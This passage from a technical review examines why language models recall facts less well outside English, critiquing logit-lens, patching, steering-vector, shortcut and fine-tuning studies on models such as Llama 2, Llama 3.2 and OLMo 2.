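Wang and colleagues then examined facts that a model got right in English but wrong in another language. On average, the correct answer still rose in the middle layers, and the wrong one overtook it only in the final layers. In individual examples from Llama 2, such as a Chinese question about the capital of West Germany, the correct English word often ranked first before the model gave a wrong answer.

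Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because the wrong answer is by definition the one that ends up first, so it has to overtake the correct one somewhere. Average ranks don't show how often the correct answer was first before that, which is what matters. For example, if the correct answer ranks 1st for half of the questions and 41st for the other half, its average rank is 21. The 11 examples are too few to settle this either. All of them ask about capitals, and one asks for the capital of Medina, which is itself a city.

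A conversion failure doesn't require an English pivot, because a model would also have to turn a language-neutral form of Ottawa into a Chinese word. In BLOOM, the lens showed a mix of English, French, Spanish and German in the middle layers, yet Wang and colleagues reached the same diagnosis. (The logit lens is unreliable on BLOOM, so the results for Llama 2 carry more weight.)

*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) tests the same diagnosis on word translation in 108 language pairs. In a significant portion of the failures, the logit lens showed the correct concept in the middle layers, but the model didn't produce the right word in the target language. A translation prompt already contains the concept, so we would expect converting it into the target language to cause a larger share of the errors in translation than in factual recall.

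### Errors with no readable answer

Lu and colleagues counted errors instead of averaging ranks. They wrote each of 477 facts as a prompt in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, for 2,862 prompts in total. The facts cover ten relations, including currencies, language families and the colors of objects. They gave the prompts, without solved examples, to Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers. They counted an English answer as readable if it was the logit lens's top word at layer 21.

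The table covers only the 2,385 prompts that were not in English.

| Outcome | Prompts | Share of prompts | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 508 | 21.3% | |
| Wrong, English answer readable | 407 | 17.1% | 21.7% |
| Wrong, English answer not readable | 1,470 | 61.6% | 78.3% |

Lu and colleagues attribute the 407 errors to conversion and the 1,470 to a failure to retrieve the answer. They looked for further evidence on both steps.

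To test conversion, the researchers gave the model the English answers and asked it to translate them. It got 56.1% right, compared with 21.3% when it had to recall the facts. This comparison exaggerates the conversion problem, because the 21.3% includes questions for which the model had retrieved nothing to convert. When the English answer was readable, the model answered correctly in 39.6% of cases, averaged over the five languages. The gap between 39.6% and 56.1% still suggests that the model translates less well during recall than it can. But it failed to translate 44% of the answers even when asked directly, so in some cases it may not know the word.

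In both recall and translation, the feed-forward parts of layers 22 to 27 are mainly responsible for producing the non-English word, but the cosine similarity between their neuron activations in the two tasks is only about 0.5. Lu and colleagues conclude that recall doesn't fully use the neurons that translate best.

For retrieval, they checked whether the relation had reached the last token. At layer 16, the top word under the lens was the relation, such as "religion", for 43.3% of the English prompts and 32.7% of the others. This gap of 11 percentage points is much smaller than the 41-point gap in accuracy, which was 61% in English and 20% in the other languages on the test half of the data. The check also looked only for English words, so if a Chinese prompt produced a state that read as 宗教 (religion), it counted as a failure.

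An experiment with attention heads is more convincing because it doesn't depend on reading words. For each relation, the researchers disabled the five heads that mattered most for English questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the non-English questions that the model had answered correctly. Disabling the heads changed little on the non-English questions it had answered wrongly, which suggests that the model hadn't been using those heads to answer them.

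Lu and colleagues describe these heads as part of an English-centric recall mechanism, but the experiment shows only that languages share them. If they had started from French questions, they might have found the same heads, and nobody would have called the mechanism French-centric. So this diagnosis doesn't require the model to recall facts through English either.

### How many of the answers were really missing?

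The 1,470 errors without a readable answer probably include many facts that the model knew. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* reports that the same model, Llama 3.2 3B, averaged 65% on KLAR across 17 languages. That test used different facts and accepted an answer anywhere in the output, but its prompts also began with three solved examples, and Lu and colleagues found that five examples greatly improved their model's recall. Examples about other subjects can't teach the model Thailand's religion, so they must help in some other way, for instance by showing what kind of answer the prompt calls for.

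The wrong answers also suggest that the model hasn't worked out the question. Lu and colleagues report that the top word at the last token was often meaningless, such as "WHAT". Von Rad and colleagues describe similar errors in OLMo 2, whose most common failure in every language was an incoherent answer, such as a random number, the word "what" or a mixture of languages. If the problem were with the fact itself, the model would more likely give a plausible wrong answer, such as the name of another city.

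A model may miss some facts because the prompts are faulty. Lu and colleagues checked their translations by hand, but the Japanese and Korean examples for animals are complete sentences that mean "Elephants are biologically classified", so nothing in them calls for the word "mammal". The Korean version of a question about the *Iliad* asks what language Greek was originally written in. Wrong answers to prompts like these are little evidence of how a model recalls facts.

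### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and colleagues examined errors only on facts that the model got right in English, while Lu and colleagues included facts that it may not know in any language. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Out of 100 non-English answers in Lu and colleagues' data, about 79 are wrong, and the English answer was readable in 17 of those. The model gets about 39% of the English questions wrong, so at most 39 of the 79 errors can concern facts that it also misses in English, which leaves at least 40 on facts that it gets right in English. Even if all 17 errors with a readable English answer are among those 40, they make up only 43% of them.

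So the choice of which errors to study could explain part of the disagreement. But by Lu and colleagues' criterion, conversion would still account for fewer than half of Llama 3.2's errors of the kind that Wang and colleagues studied.

The criterion is fragile because the result depends heavily on which layer is used. The English answer was readable in 12% of the errors at layer 20, 22% at layer 21, between 23% and 25% at layers 22 to 25, and 51% at layer 26. With layer 26 as the cutoff, conversion would be the larger category.

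The high figure at layer 26 may not be meaningful, though, because the figure is still 43% at the final layer, 27. The lens should show the model's actual prediction there, so a wrong answer should match the correct English one only if the model answered in English or the match is spurious. Spurious matches are possible because Lu and colleagues accepted any token that forms part of the correct answer, so "is" would count as a match for "Spanish".

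The two studies also used different models and prompts. Llama 2 7B got 71% of KLAR right on average, so it can do the task and most of its errors are exceptions. Llama 3.2 3B failed on nearly four fifths of Lu and colleagues' prompts. A model that struggles to understand the task will make many errors before the conversion step, and these would hide a conversion problem of the size Wang and colleagues suspect. The simplest way to test this would be to run both models on the same prompts, which neither study did.

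### Does a readable English answer prove that the model knows the fact?

English questions are a check because they need no conversion. The table gives percentages for the test half of Lu and colleagues' data. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Language of question | English answer readable | Right when readable | Right overall | Errors with a readable English answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
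| English | 56 | 81 | 61 | 27 |
| French | 54 | 72 | 46 | 28 |
| Spanish | 46 | 50 | 36 | 36 |
| Korean | 19 | 40 | 10 | 13 |
| Japanese | 12 | 34 | 6 | 8 |
| Chinese | 18 | 0 | 2 | 18 |

When the question was in English, the model lost 19% of the answers that had been readable, and these losses make up 27% of its errors in English. Lu and colleagues would have attributed the same losses to conversion if the question had been in another language. In the five other languages together, the model lost 51% of the readable answers. If it would have lost 19% even without conversion, more than a third of the errors attributed to conversion have another cause.

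The Chinese results look like the clearest case of failed conversion, since none of the readable answers led to a correct Chinese one. But 2% accuracy on questions such as what color a banana is is so low that the prompts or the scoring may be partly responsible.

A readable answer can get lost because it scored only slightly higher than a wrong one. Suppose "Ottawa" scores just above "Toronto" in the middle layers, and the last layers reverse their order. The model would then answer 多伦多 (Toronto) because its recall of the fact was uncertain, not because it mistranslated "Ottawa". Wang and colleagues tracked the wrong answer only in the language of the question, so their curves can't show whether its English equivalent scored nearly as high as the correct answer. If "Toronto" stayed far below "Ottawa" until 多伦多 became the top answer, the evidence for a conversion failure would be much stronger.

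The lens can also show the correct answer by chance. If it shows "piano" for most musicians, it will be right about the pianists, even if the model has learned nothing about them. Researchers could test for this by counting how often the lens shows the correct answer to a *different* question with the same relation. They could also use invented names. If "piano" is still the top word for a musician who doesn't exist, the model has only recognized that the question is about an instrument.

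These checks would show whether the answer depends on the subject, but not whether the model can use the answer. Testing that would require patching, which neither study did. Researchers could copy the hidden state from a failed Chinese question about Canada into an English question about the capital of Japan. If the model then answered "Ottawa", that would show the state contained a usable answer. The controls would be states from failed questions about Canada in which "Ottawa" wasn't readable, and states from Chinese questions about other countries.

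Wang and colleagues' evidence is stronger in one respect. They selected facts that the model got right in English, so their reason for thinking the model knows these facts doesn't rely on the lens. A correct answer to one wording can still be a guess, so requiring correct answers to several of KLAR's five English wordings would be better.

A model can know a fact even when its answer is unreadable at an intermediate layer. Of the 508 correct answers in Lu and colleagues' data, 123 had no readable English answer at layer 21. When Wang and colleagues took the lens's top word at layer 30 of Llama 2 as the answer to an English question, it was right 43% of the time, while the model's full answers were right 81% of the time. One likely reason is that many answers take more than one token.

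### Names that the model doesn't connect

A model can't use what it knows about Canada if it doesn't recognize the country's name in Korean. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* tests this explanation on KLAR with 12 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. The models translated every subject and object between all 136 pairs of the 17 languages. For each pair, the researchers compared the accuracy of these translations with the overlap of correct answers to the factual questions.

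In every model, the correlation between the two was above 0.7 for subjects and above 0.5 for objects. Some correlation would arise in any case, because a model that has seen a lot of Spanish will be better at both translating and answering in Spanish. Shared spelling would also help with both. For objects, the test itself creates part of the correlation, because a model can't answer correctly in two languages unless it can produce the object in both.

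The researchers also looked at individual facts. They called a fact aligned if the model correctly translated its subject or its object in at least one direction between the two languages. The model got fewer than 10% of the unaligned facts right in both languages, which supports the idea that a model needs to connect the names across languages.

A lack of alignment explains few errors in the better multilingual models, however. Llama 3.1 8B aligned 99% of the facts but answered only 60% correctly in both languages. Of the about 142,000 cases in which it failed in at least one language, only about 2,000, or just over 1%, involved a fact that wasn't aligned. In OLMo 2 7B, which learned mostly from English, the share was up to 23%.

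These shares probably underestimate the problem, because a model needs only one successful translation out of four to pass. It could translate "French" into Korean but fail to recognize the Korean name of the country. A stricter count, limited to the subject and to the direction that matters, would be more informative. The researchers also set aside facts that a model doesn't know in any language, although their data include such facts.

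This explanation doesn't require English. A Korean name and a Russian name could both lead to the same neutral concept, and 120 of the 136 language pairs don't include English. Adding the English name to a question improves the answers, especially in the larger OLMo models, but the study didn't test adding a Spanish or Russian name for comparison.

### Separate spaces in larger models

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, argue that models answer inconsistently when they process each language in a space of its own. They tested three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. At intervals of four layers, they used the logit lens to compare two probabilities:

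log ratio = log (P(options in the language of the question) / P(options in English))

The ratio is below 0 when the hidden states are closer to the English words and above 0 when they are closer to words in the language of the question.

The ratio was below 0 in the middle layers of the smaller models. In Gemma 2 27B, it was above 0 from layer 22 onward, and the larger Qwen models showed a similar trend. Languages with a higher ratio generally had lower accuracy and less consistent answers. Lim and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to leave the shared, English-like space. They think leaving it does less harm in larger models because these have enough capacity to store and retrieve knowledge in each language separately.

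The correlations are not conclusive. In Qwen 2.5, the correlation for consistency on a reading test weakened with model size, from −0.4 in the smallest model to 0 in the largest. On a test of everyday common sense, it stayed at −0.9 in all three sizes, but this test covers only ten languages. Script could also explain some of the correlation. Languages that don't use the Latin alphabet share few tokens with English, so their ratio can move further from 0, and models tend to do worse in them anyway.

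The ratio also may not measure separate processing, because it would rise in a larger model that placed Korean words closer to its concepts, even if all languages still shared those concepts. Lim and colleagues found that hidden states in Gemma 2 27B clustered by language, but they would also cluster this way if the model added a language-specific part to a shared concept. Anthropic's comparison of two Claude models suggests that larger models process languages less separately, since the larger model shared a higher proportion of its features between languages.

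If the claim about larger models is right, it counts against the English-space hypothesis, because the best models would rely least on English. It would also make separate processing a poor explanation for missed facts in general, since the models that separate their languages most are the most accurate. Only one of the three tests mainly requires knowledge that isn't in the prompt, so the study provides more evidence about understanding and reasoning than about factual recall.

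### The same answer with less confidence

A model may prefer the same answer in both languages but be less sure of it in one. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a change in the scale of the scores a model gives to possible answers. Suppose a model is asked for Canada's capital in English and gives Ottawa a score of 4, Toronto 2 and Montreal 1. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. If the scores are half as large in Korean, the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. The model would then be wrong in more than a third of its runs, although Ottawa is still its most likely answer.

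If the fact were missing in Korean, the model should favor some other answer, and asking it repeatedly wouldn't help. The two explanations therefore predict different results when researchers combine many answers to the same question. With N answers per language,

(distance between the averages)² ≈ (systematic difference)² + random variation / N

The random part shrinks as N grows, and the systematic part stays.

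Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers per question from five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from ECLeKTic, which tests facts from articles that exist in only one language's Wikipedia, and from exams, with the question and answer options in different languages. As the researchers combined more answers, results in the original language and the other languages moved closer together. They estimate that about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions and 95% of the exam questions show no systematic difference between languages.

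The decrease alone proves little, because the random part shrinks whether or not there is a systematic difference. The 90% is more relevant because it is the share of questions for which the remaining distance was about as small as the distance between correct answers. But for ECLeKTic, the researchers averaged the answers from all 11 other languages. If the model made a different mistake in each language, some of these mistakes could cancel out.

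One of Piratla and colleagues' examples also fits the theory less well than it first appears. When asked what year the organization Kreeda Bharti was founded, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave answers that averaged 1991.7, close to the correct 1992. But when the researchers turned off the randomness in its sampling, it answered 1986 every time. If 1992 had been the model's most likely answer, it should have given that year in this setting. The researchers suspect that the setting changed the text leading up to the answer. They may be right, but an average near the correct year doesn't show that the correct year was the most likely answer.

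Differences between answer distributions don't settle the question either. Manev found average distances ranging from 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. In the Ottawa example, the English and Korean distributions are about 0.2 apart, even though the most likely answer is the same in both. Distances of this size could therefore come from lower confidence, different most likely answers or both.

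Lower confidence fits a shared store of facts, whether that store is English-like or language-neutral. It fits less well with a separate store for each language, because separate stores should often contain different answers. However, the models in this study can write out their reasoning before answering, and Gemini 3 Flash is known to do so mostly in English. The results may therefore reflect how reliably a model translates a question into English text rather than what happens in its hidden states.

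### English states in failed runs

Multiple-choice tests can show whether a model still makes errors when it doesn't have to convert its answer into another language, because it only has to give a letter from A to D. *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2026) used this format with Llama 3.1 8B. On a reading test, the model got 80% right in English, 69% in Italian and 55% in Hindi and Thai. Late conversion can't explain these gaps.

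To find out where the model goes wrong, Ravisankar and colleagues took questions it answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. They copied a hidden state from the English run into the run that failed. The copied state might carry only the letter of the correct answer, so they repeated the test with a state from an unrelated English question whose answer was the same letter.

The clearest result came from 148 questions that the model had answered incorrectly in Italian. When the researchers copied the state of the second-to-last token at layer 14 of 32 into the Italian run, the model switched to the correct answer for 68.9% of them. For 41.2% of the 148, only the state from the matching English question worked. In these cases, the copied state must have carried information about the question itself that the Italian run had apparently not computed by the middle layers.

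This is stronger evidence than a correlation, and the studies of factual recall lack a control like the one with the same letter. However, the experiment tests reading comprehension, so the model has to understand a passage that contains the answer rather than recall a fact. The experiment also shows only that a failed run can use the right information when it comes from elsewhere, not that the run already had it.

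*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in questions that require combining information from two documents. Models mostly did worse when the documents and the question were in different languages, and the main errors were wrong facts and imprecise answers. Answers in the wrong language were more common for questions in Arabic, Chinese and Russian, but they were not the main problem even there. So when the prompt supplies the facts, most errors seem to arise before the model puts its answer into words.

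Ravisankar and colleagues describe the states from failed runs as misaligned with English. They copied states only from English runs, which were also the successful ones, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of English from the benefit of representing the question well. If a state from a correct Spanish run repaired the Italian answer equally well, the model would need a good representation of the question but not an English one.

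## Can the lost answers be recovered inside the model?

If a model holds an answer that it fails to give, researchers should be able to recover the answer by changing something inside the model. Such a change also tests the explanation that motivated it, but success alone doesn't prove the explanation right. For example, a change meant to repair the conversion from English might work simply because it provides information about what kind of answer to give. English questions are again a useful control, because if the change improves those answers too, part of its effect probably has nothing to do with language.

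### Two vectors for Llama 3.2

Lu and colleagues had diagnosed two faults in Llama 3.2 3B, failed conversion and failed retrieval, and they built one vector for each. They used about 40% of their data to build the vectors, 10% to choose the settings and 50% for the test.

The translation vector is the difference between two averages of the last token's hidden state:

d(l) = mean of h(l) over translation prompts − mean of h(l) over recall prompts

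A recall prompt might ask in Spanish how biologists classify elephants. The matching translation prompt gives the English answer, "mammal", and asks for the Spanish word. The averages for the two kinds of prompt cover the same answers, so subtracting one from the other should largely cancel out the answers and leave whatever distinguishes translating from recalling. The researchers added this difference, d(21), to the last token's state at layer 21 of 28 while the model was recalling a fact. Using a separate vector for each language worked about as well as using this one for all of them.

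The recall vector comes from prompts with five solved examples before the question. It is the average state at layer 3, added at double strength to prompts without examples:

r = mean of h(3) over prompts with five examples

h(3) := h(3) + 2r

The same r is used for all ten relations and every language, so it can't specify which fact to retrieve. It also enters the model long before the relation becomes readable, at around layer 16.

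The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with about 250 test questions per language.

| Language | No vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2 | 25 | 36 | 42 |
| Japanese | 6 | 19 | 31 | 34 |
| Korean | 10 | 24 | 29 | 29 |
| French | 46 | 47 | 46 | 48 |
| Spanish | 36 | 41 | 54 | 53 |
| English | 61 | 59 | 72 | 64 |

For the last column, the researchers moved the translation vector to layer 25 and doubled it. They report a combined gain of 19 points on average and 37.6 points in the lowest-scoring language, slightly less than the gains calculated from the columns.

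The translation vector seems to do what Lu and colleagues intended. Averaged over the five non-English languages, the model's accuracy on questions with a readable English answer rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. But the vector must also have done more than translate answers that were already readable. Before the intervention, the English answer was readable for 18% of the Chinese questions, and the model got another 2% right without a readable answer. Translating the readable answers could therefore have raised Chinese accuracy to 20% at most, but it reached 25%. In Japanese, the limit would have been 14%, and accuracy reached 19%. Lu and colleagues noticed that the vector made more English answers readable, often where the lens had shown a meaningless word.

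The two remedies also overlap. The recall vector, which is inserted 18 layers earlier and targets the other fault, raised the conversion rate from 39.6% to 61.1% on its own. Adding the translation vector raised it only to 61.3%. Separately, the vectors improved average accuracy by 11 and 19 points, but together they improved it by only 21, less than two independent repairs should have.

A simpler explanation is that both vectors indicate that the prompt calls for a short answer of a certain kind. This would also explain why the recall vector improved English results by 11 points, even though an English question doesn't need to be routed into English. Five solved examples in the prompt supply the same information and work better than the vectors. Lu and colleagues expected this, because real examples also show the model which relation and language to use.

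One result does link the recall vector to retrieval. On prompts that the model had answered wrongly, disabling the attention heads that matter most for English recall made little difference at first, but it lowered performance once the researchers added the vector. The vector therefore makes the model use heads on failed prompts that it relies on for successful ones. This is further evidence of a shared retrieval mechanism, though not of an English one. It would help to compare a recall vector built only from Korean examples with one built only from English examples, and to try one built from an unrelated task, such as arithmetic. If the arithmetic vector worked nearly as well, the benefit would have little to do with facts.

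Lu and colleagues also had the model translate each question into English, answer it, and translate the answer back. This did worse than the vectors because errors accumulated. For example, the model turned an unfinished Chinese sentence about how biologists classify frogs into a complete English one, which left nothing to fill in. It also mistook Victor Hugo's novel *Notre-Dame de Paris* for the cathedral and gave its original language as Latin.

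The vectors also helped with relations that the researchers hadn't used to build them, and were competitive there with fine-tuning (further training of the weights). But the test covers only familiar relations, such as currencies, religions and the colors of objects, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single model. A vector that helps a small model name a currency may not help it recall an obscure fact that it learned from one German article.

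### A shortcut past the last layers

Wang and colleagues blamed the last layers of Llama 2 and BLOOM for spoiling answers that the models had already retrieved, so they tried to skip those layers. They replaced them with a linear function that estimates the final state h(N) from an earlier one, h(n):

h(N) ≈ β W h(n) + b

The matrix W describes how the final state changes when h(n) changes slightly, averaged over facts that the model answered correctly. For example, suppose a state is a single number and the last layers square it. At h = 3, the slope of the square is 6, so the straight-line estimate is 6h − 9. This gives the correct value of 9 at h = 3, but 15 instead of 16 at h = 4. The shortcut keeps the average effect of the last layers and discards more complicated variation between questions. The factor β compensates for W's tendency to underestimate changes.

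Each language has one shortcut, built from 25 correct answers per relation. The shortcut starts at layer 30 of 32 in Llama 2 and layer 21 of 24 in BLOOM. The table shows average accuracy on KLAR in percent.

| Method | Llama 2 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 71.5 | 43.2 |
| Linear shortcut | 76.1 | 51.7 |
| Translate the question into English and the answer back | 53.9 | 28.0 |
| Translate the lens's top word at the shortcut layer | 13.9 | 15.7 |
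| Fine-tuning on 25 facts per relation | 72.3 | 31.7 |

(The fine-tuning figure for Llama 2 is doubtful. The accuracies that the paper lists for the 12 languages average 68.5%, which is below the unmodified model.)

The gain fits the diagnosis, since the models do better without the full computation of their last layers. But the last layers also spoil answers that need no conversion, because the shortcut helped in English too. In Llama 2, it removed about a fifth of the errors in English and a sixth of those in the other languages. In BLOOM, English improved by 11.4 points and the other languages by 7.9 on average.

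The test probably overstates the benefit as well. Wang and colleagues chose the settings for each language to maximize accuracy and tested the shortcut on all of KLAR, including the facts they had built it from. BLOOM's accuracy on questions about continents rose from 19% to 56%. These questions make up 8% of the facts but account for about a third of BLOOM's gain. There are only a few continents, so a general shift towards the most common answer could produce a jump like this. Building the shortcut on some relations and testing it on others would show how much of the gain remains.

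Translating questions into English usually lowered accuracy. Llama 2 got 67% right when asked directly in Russian but 48% when Google Translate put the question into English and the answer back into Russian. Part of the loss must come from mistranslated names. Chinese was the exception, with accuracy rising from 54% to 60%, about as good as the shortcut's 61%. So translation can recover some answers where a model is weak, but it loses many others.

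### Supplying the English name

*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* tests whether supplying the subject's English name in the prompt helps if a model fails to connect, for example, フランス with France. The English name either replaces the original name or is added in brackets. This remedy needs no access to the model's hidden states. The table shows accuracy and the overlap of correct answers between languages, both in percent, for four of the 12 models.

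| Model | Accuracy: original / replaced / added | Overlap: original / replaced / added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 73 / 75 / 76 | 78 / 81 / 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 / 75 / 76 | 74 / 80 / 82 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 27 / 28 / 31 | 27 / 24 / 28 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43 / 54 / 56 | 39 / 52 / 55 |

In every model, adding the English name worked better than replacing the original name with it, so the original still seems to help. Larger models gained less in the multilingual families, presumably because they already recognize most names, but gained more in the English-centric OLMo 2 family. The OLMo 2 result makes sense if the English name gives access to facts learned from English text, because a larger model has more of these facts to recover.

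The effect is surprisingly large. Adding the English name removed about a sixth of Llama 3.1's errors, yet only about 1% of the model's failures had involved a fact whose names it couldn't translate. Either the translation test was too lenient, or the English name helps in some other way. For example, adding it means the prompt mentions the subject twice, which might itself help. Repeating the Japanese name would test this.

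The researchers also found that the correct object ranked higher under the logit lens in several languages, not just in English. They take this as a sign that the English name strengthens a shared representation, which works through a pivot language. The result shows that using English helps the models recall the answer, especially OLMo 2, but it doesn't show that they normally go through English to answer a Japanese question.

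### Steering towards another language's answers

Manev worked in the opposite direction. He asked Gemma 3 12B questions in English and tried to make it answer as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Many of the questions have more than one defensible answer. The chess champion Boris Spassky, for instance, was born in the Soviet Union and later became a French citizen. So Manev was trying to change which answers the model gives, not necessarily to correct mistakes.

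For the steering vector, Manev paired an answer that the model favored in the other language with one that it favored in English, and presented both as options in an English prompt:

v(l) = mean of (state with the other language's answer − state with the English answer)

He compared this with prompting the model to take the perspective of a typical person from the country, and with training a small add-on to the weights to make the other language's answers more likely. The table shows the distance between the answers to English questions and those in the target language, where 0 means an identical mix. These results come from the set of answer pairs that gave the most reliable effects.

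| Target | No change | Perspective prompt | Steering vector | Trained add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| German | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Spanish | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

All the methods moved the answers in the intended direction, though the Spanish changes were not statistically significant. The simplest method did best, which suggests the model can already reach the other answers from an English prompt but selects different ones by default. That would be hard to explain if the model could access those answers only when asked in Bulgarian. But many of them probably appear in English text too, so the experiment is weak evidence about facts that a model can't recall in English at all.

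The vectors also risked making results worse. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector did so for 182 ordinary subjects and improved results for only 36. The benefit also did not extend to everyday customs. On multiple-choice questions about topics such as dinner times, the unmodified model chose the option typical of the target country 32.7% of the time. The vector raised this to 33.3%, and the trained add-on left it at 32.7%. The perspective prompt raised it to 86%, but that prompt tells the model to answer like a local, so the result partly measures whether the model follows instructions.

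### Training a model to be consistent

Von Rad and colleagues used PolyFact to compare four ways of training OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the correct answer in each language separately.
- DCO trains it to distribute its probability over the answers in the same way in every language.
- CM-Align uses the model's behavior in English as the standard for the other languages.
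- GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at a question and learns from the better ones.

In their version of GRPO, each attempt answers the same question in all 12 languages and earns

R = sum of r over the 12 languages + 1 if all 12 answers are correct

Here r is 1 for the correct option, 0 for a wrong option and −0.5 for anything else. Eleven correct answers and one wrong option earn 11 points, while 12 correct answers earn 13, so a correct answer in the last language adds two points instead of one.

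The next table gives each model's original percentages and then the changes in percentage points. PolyFact accuracy is for the nine better-resourced languages. KLAR, where the models had to write their answers, covers seven languages that were part of the training and ten that were not.

| Model and method | PolyFact accuracy | PolyFact, right in all 12 languages | KLAR, trained languages | KLAR, other languages |
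|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, original | 46.7 | 1.7 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
| Supervised | +4.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +4.7 | +6.3 | +4.0 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +2.6 | +11.8 | +8.9 |
| GRPO | +2.7 | +0.2 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, original | 54.2 | 5.3 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Supervised | +6.9 | +3.4 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +5.2 | +6.5 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.6 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| GRPO | +5.2 | +2.4 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

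No method worked best in every case. Supervised training gave the largest gains on PolyFact's own multiple-choice questions, but much less of that improvement carried over to written answers. CM-Align worked best for written answers in OLMo 2, where English is by far the strongest language, and GRPO worked best in Qwen 2.5. Using English as the standard therefore seems most useful when a model recalls far more facts in English than in any other language.

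GRPO's gains in languages left out of its training data are the best sign that it gave models access to facts they already held. OLMo 2 had no GRPO training in Dutch, yet its Dutch accuracy on KLAR rose from 24% to 36%. But English again improved too, from 63% to 74%, and von Rad and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's gain to fewer incoherent answers. Much of the recovery may therefore come from the model learning to give a proper answer, as with the vectors for Llama 3.2.

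Some answers changed as they would if GRPO had repaired the conversion from English into the target language. In one Spanish example, OLMo 2 had "London" available but failed to produce "Londres" until after GRPO. But GRPO caused nearly as many errors of this type as it fixed. Von Rad and colleagues suspect that their training data is the cause, because Wikidata often lists the English form of a name as the correct answer in other languages.

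Training on more parallel text didn't help the models recall facts. The researchers trained OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 on another 235.5 million tokens, mostly from translated TED talks. Accuracy on KLAR fell by 7.5 points in OLMo 2 and 8.8 in Qwen 2.5 in the trained languages, and by 5 and 12 points, respectively, in other languages. OLMo 2's accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed, so it probably hadn't forgotten the facts. The new text seems to have disrupted how it writes answers.

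The gains also did not extend to harder questions. On Global MMLU, which requires more reasoning, GRPO changed average accuracy by between −2.1 and +0.6 points.

### Did the models become less specialized by language?

Von Rad and colleagues associate GRPO with reduced language specialization, but their neuron counts don't show this. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active in each language, rescaled these frequencies so that they added up to 1, and computed the entropy:

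entropy = −sum of p × log p over the 12 languages

A neuron active in only one language has an entropy of 0, and one equally active in all 12 has the maximum, log 12. The researchers classified the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as language-specific and assigned each to the language in which it was most active.

In OLMo 2, GRPO raised the number of English-specific neurons from 1,671 to 2,310, while the number fell from 424 to 271 for Bengali and from 337 to 232 for Swahili. Supervised training changed the counts little. Despite GRPO's apparent shift toward English, the counts can't show whether specialization rose or fell overall. The number of language-specific neurons is fixed at 1% of all neurons, so any gain for English has to come from other languages.

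Two other changes after GRPO suggest reorganization. Language-specific neurons tended to be in later layers, and the attention heads that matter for particular languages were less concentrated in the first layer. This could mean that the model uses representations shared across languages through more of its layers, but nobody has switched these components off to see whether the improved answers depend on them.

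Sharing more components across languages didn't guarantee better recall. Supervised training raised the overlap between the important attention heads for German and French from 25% to 90%. GRPO increased overlap less but improved OLMo 2's written answers far more.

### When languages agree on the wrong answer

A model can become more consistent across languages by copying its English mistakes into every language. In Kang and Kim's test on Korean exam questions, Llama 3.1 reliably got 51 questions right only in Korean and 27 only in English. If an intervention made every Korean answer match the English one, the two languages would agree perfectly, but the model would lose 51 correct answers in Korean and gain only 27.

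DCO shows a milder version of this trade-off. In OLMo 2, the share of PolyFact questions the model got right in all 12 languages rose from 1.7% to 6.4%, but the share it got wrong in all 12 also rose, from 1.5% to 4.1%. Accuracy improved from 37% to 42% in Russian and fell from 76% to 72% in English. In Qwen 2.5, however, DCO improved English accuracy too. Von Rad and colleagues warn that training for consistency can spread incorrect or biased facts to more languages.

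For the shortcut, Wang and colleagues report the overlap of correct answers, which can't reveal this problem because it ignores wrong answers. This measure also depends on the answer key being correct. Manev checked KLAR by hand and found incorrect answers and translation errors, so a model that improves on KLAR may occasionally be learning to give a wrong answer.

For some questions, the correct answer depends on the country. One of Manev's questions asks what people usually do with empty plastic water bottles. In Germany, people return them to a machine at the supermarket and get their deposit back. The English-centric answer is that they put them in the recycling bin at home. If a model gives that answer to someone in Germany who asks in German, it is consistent across languages but wrong.
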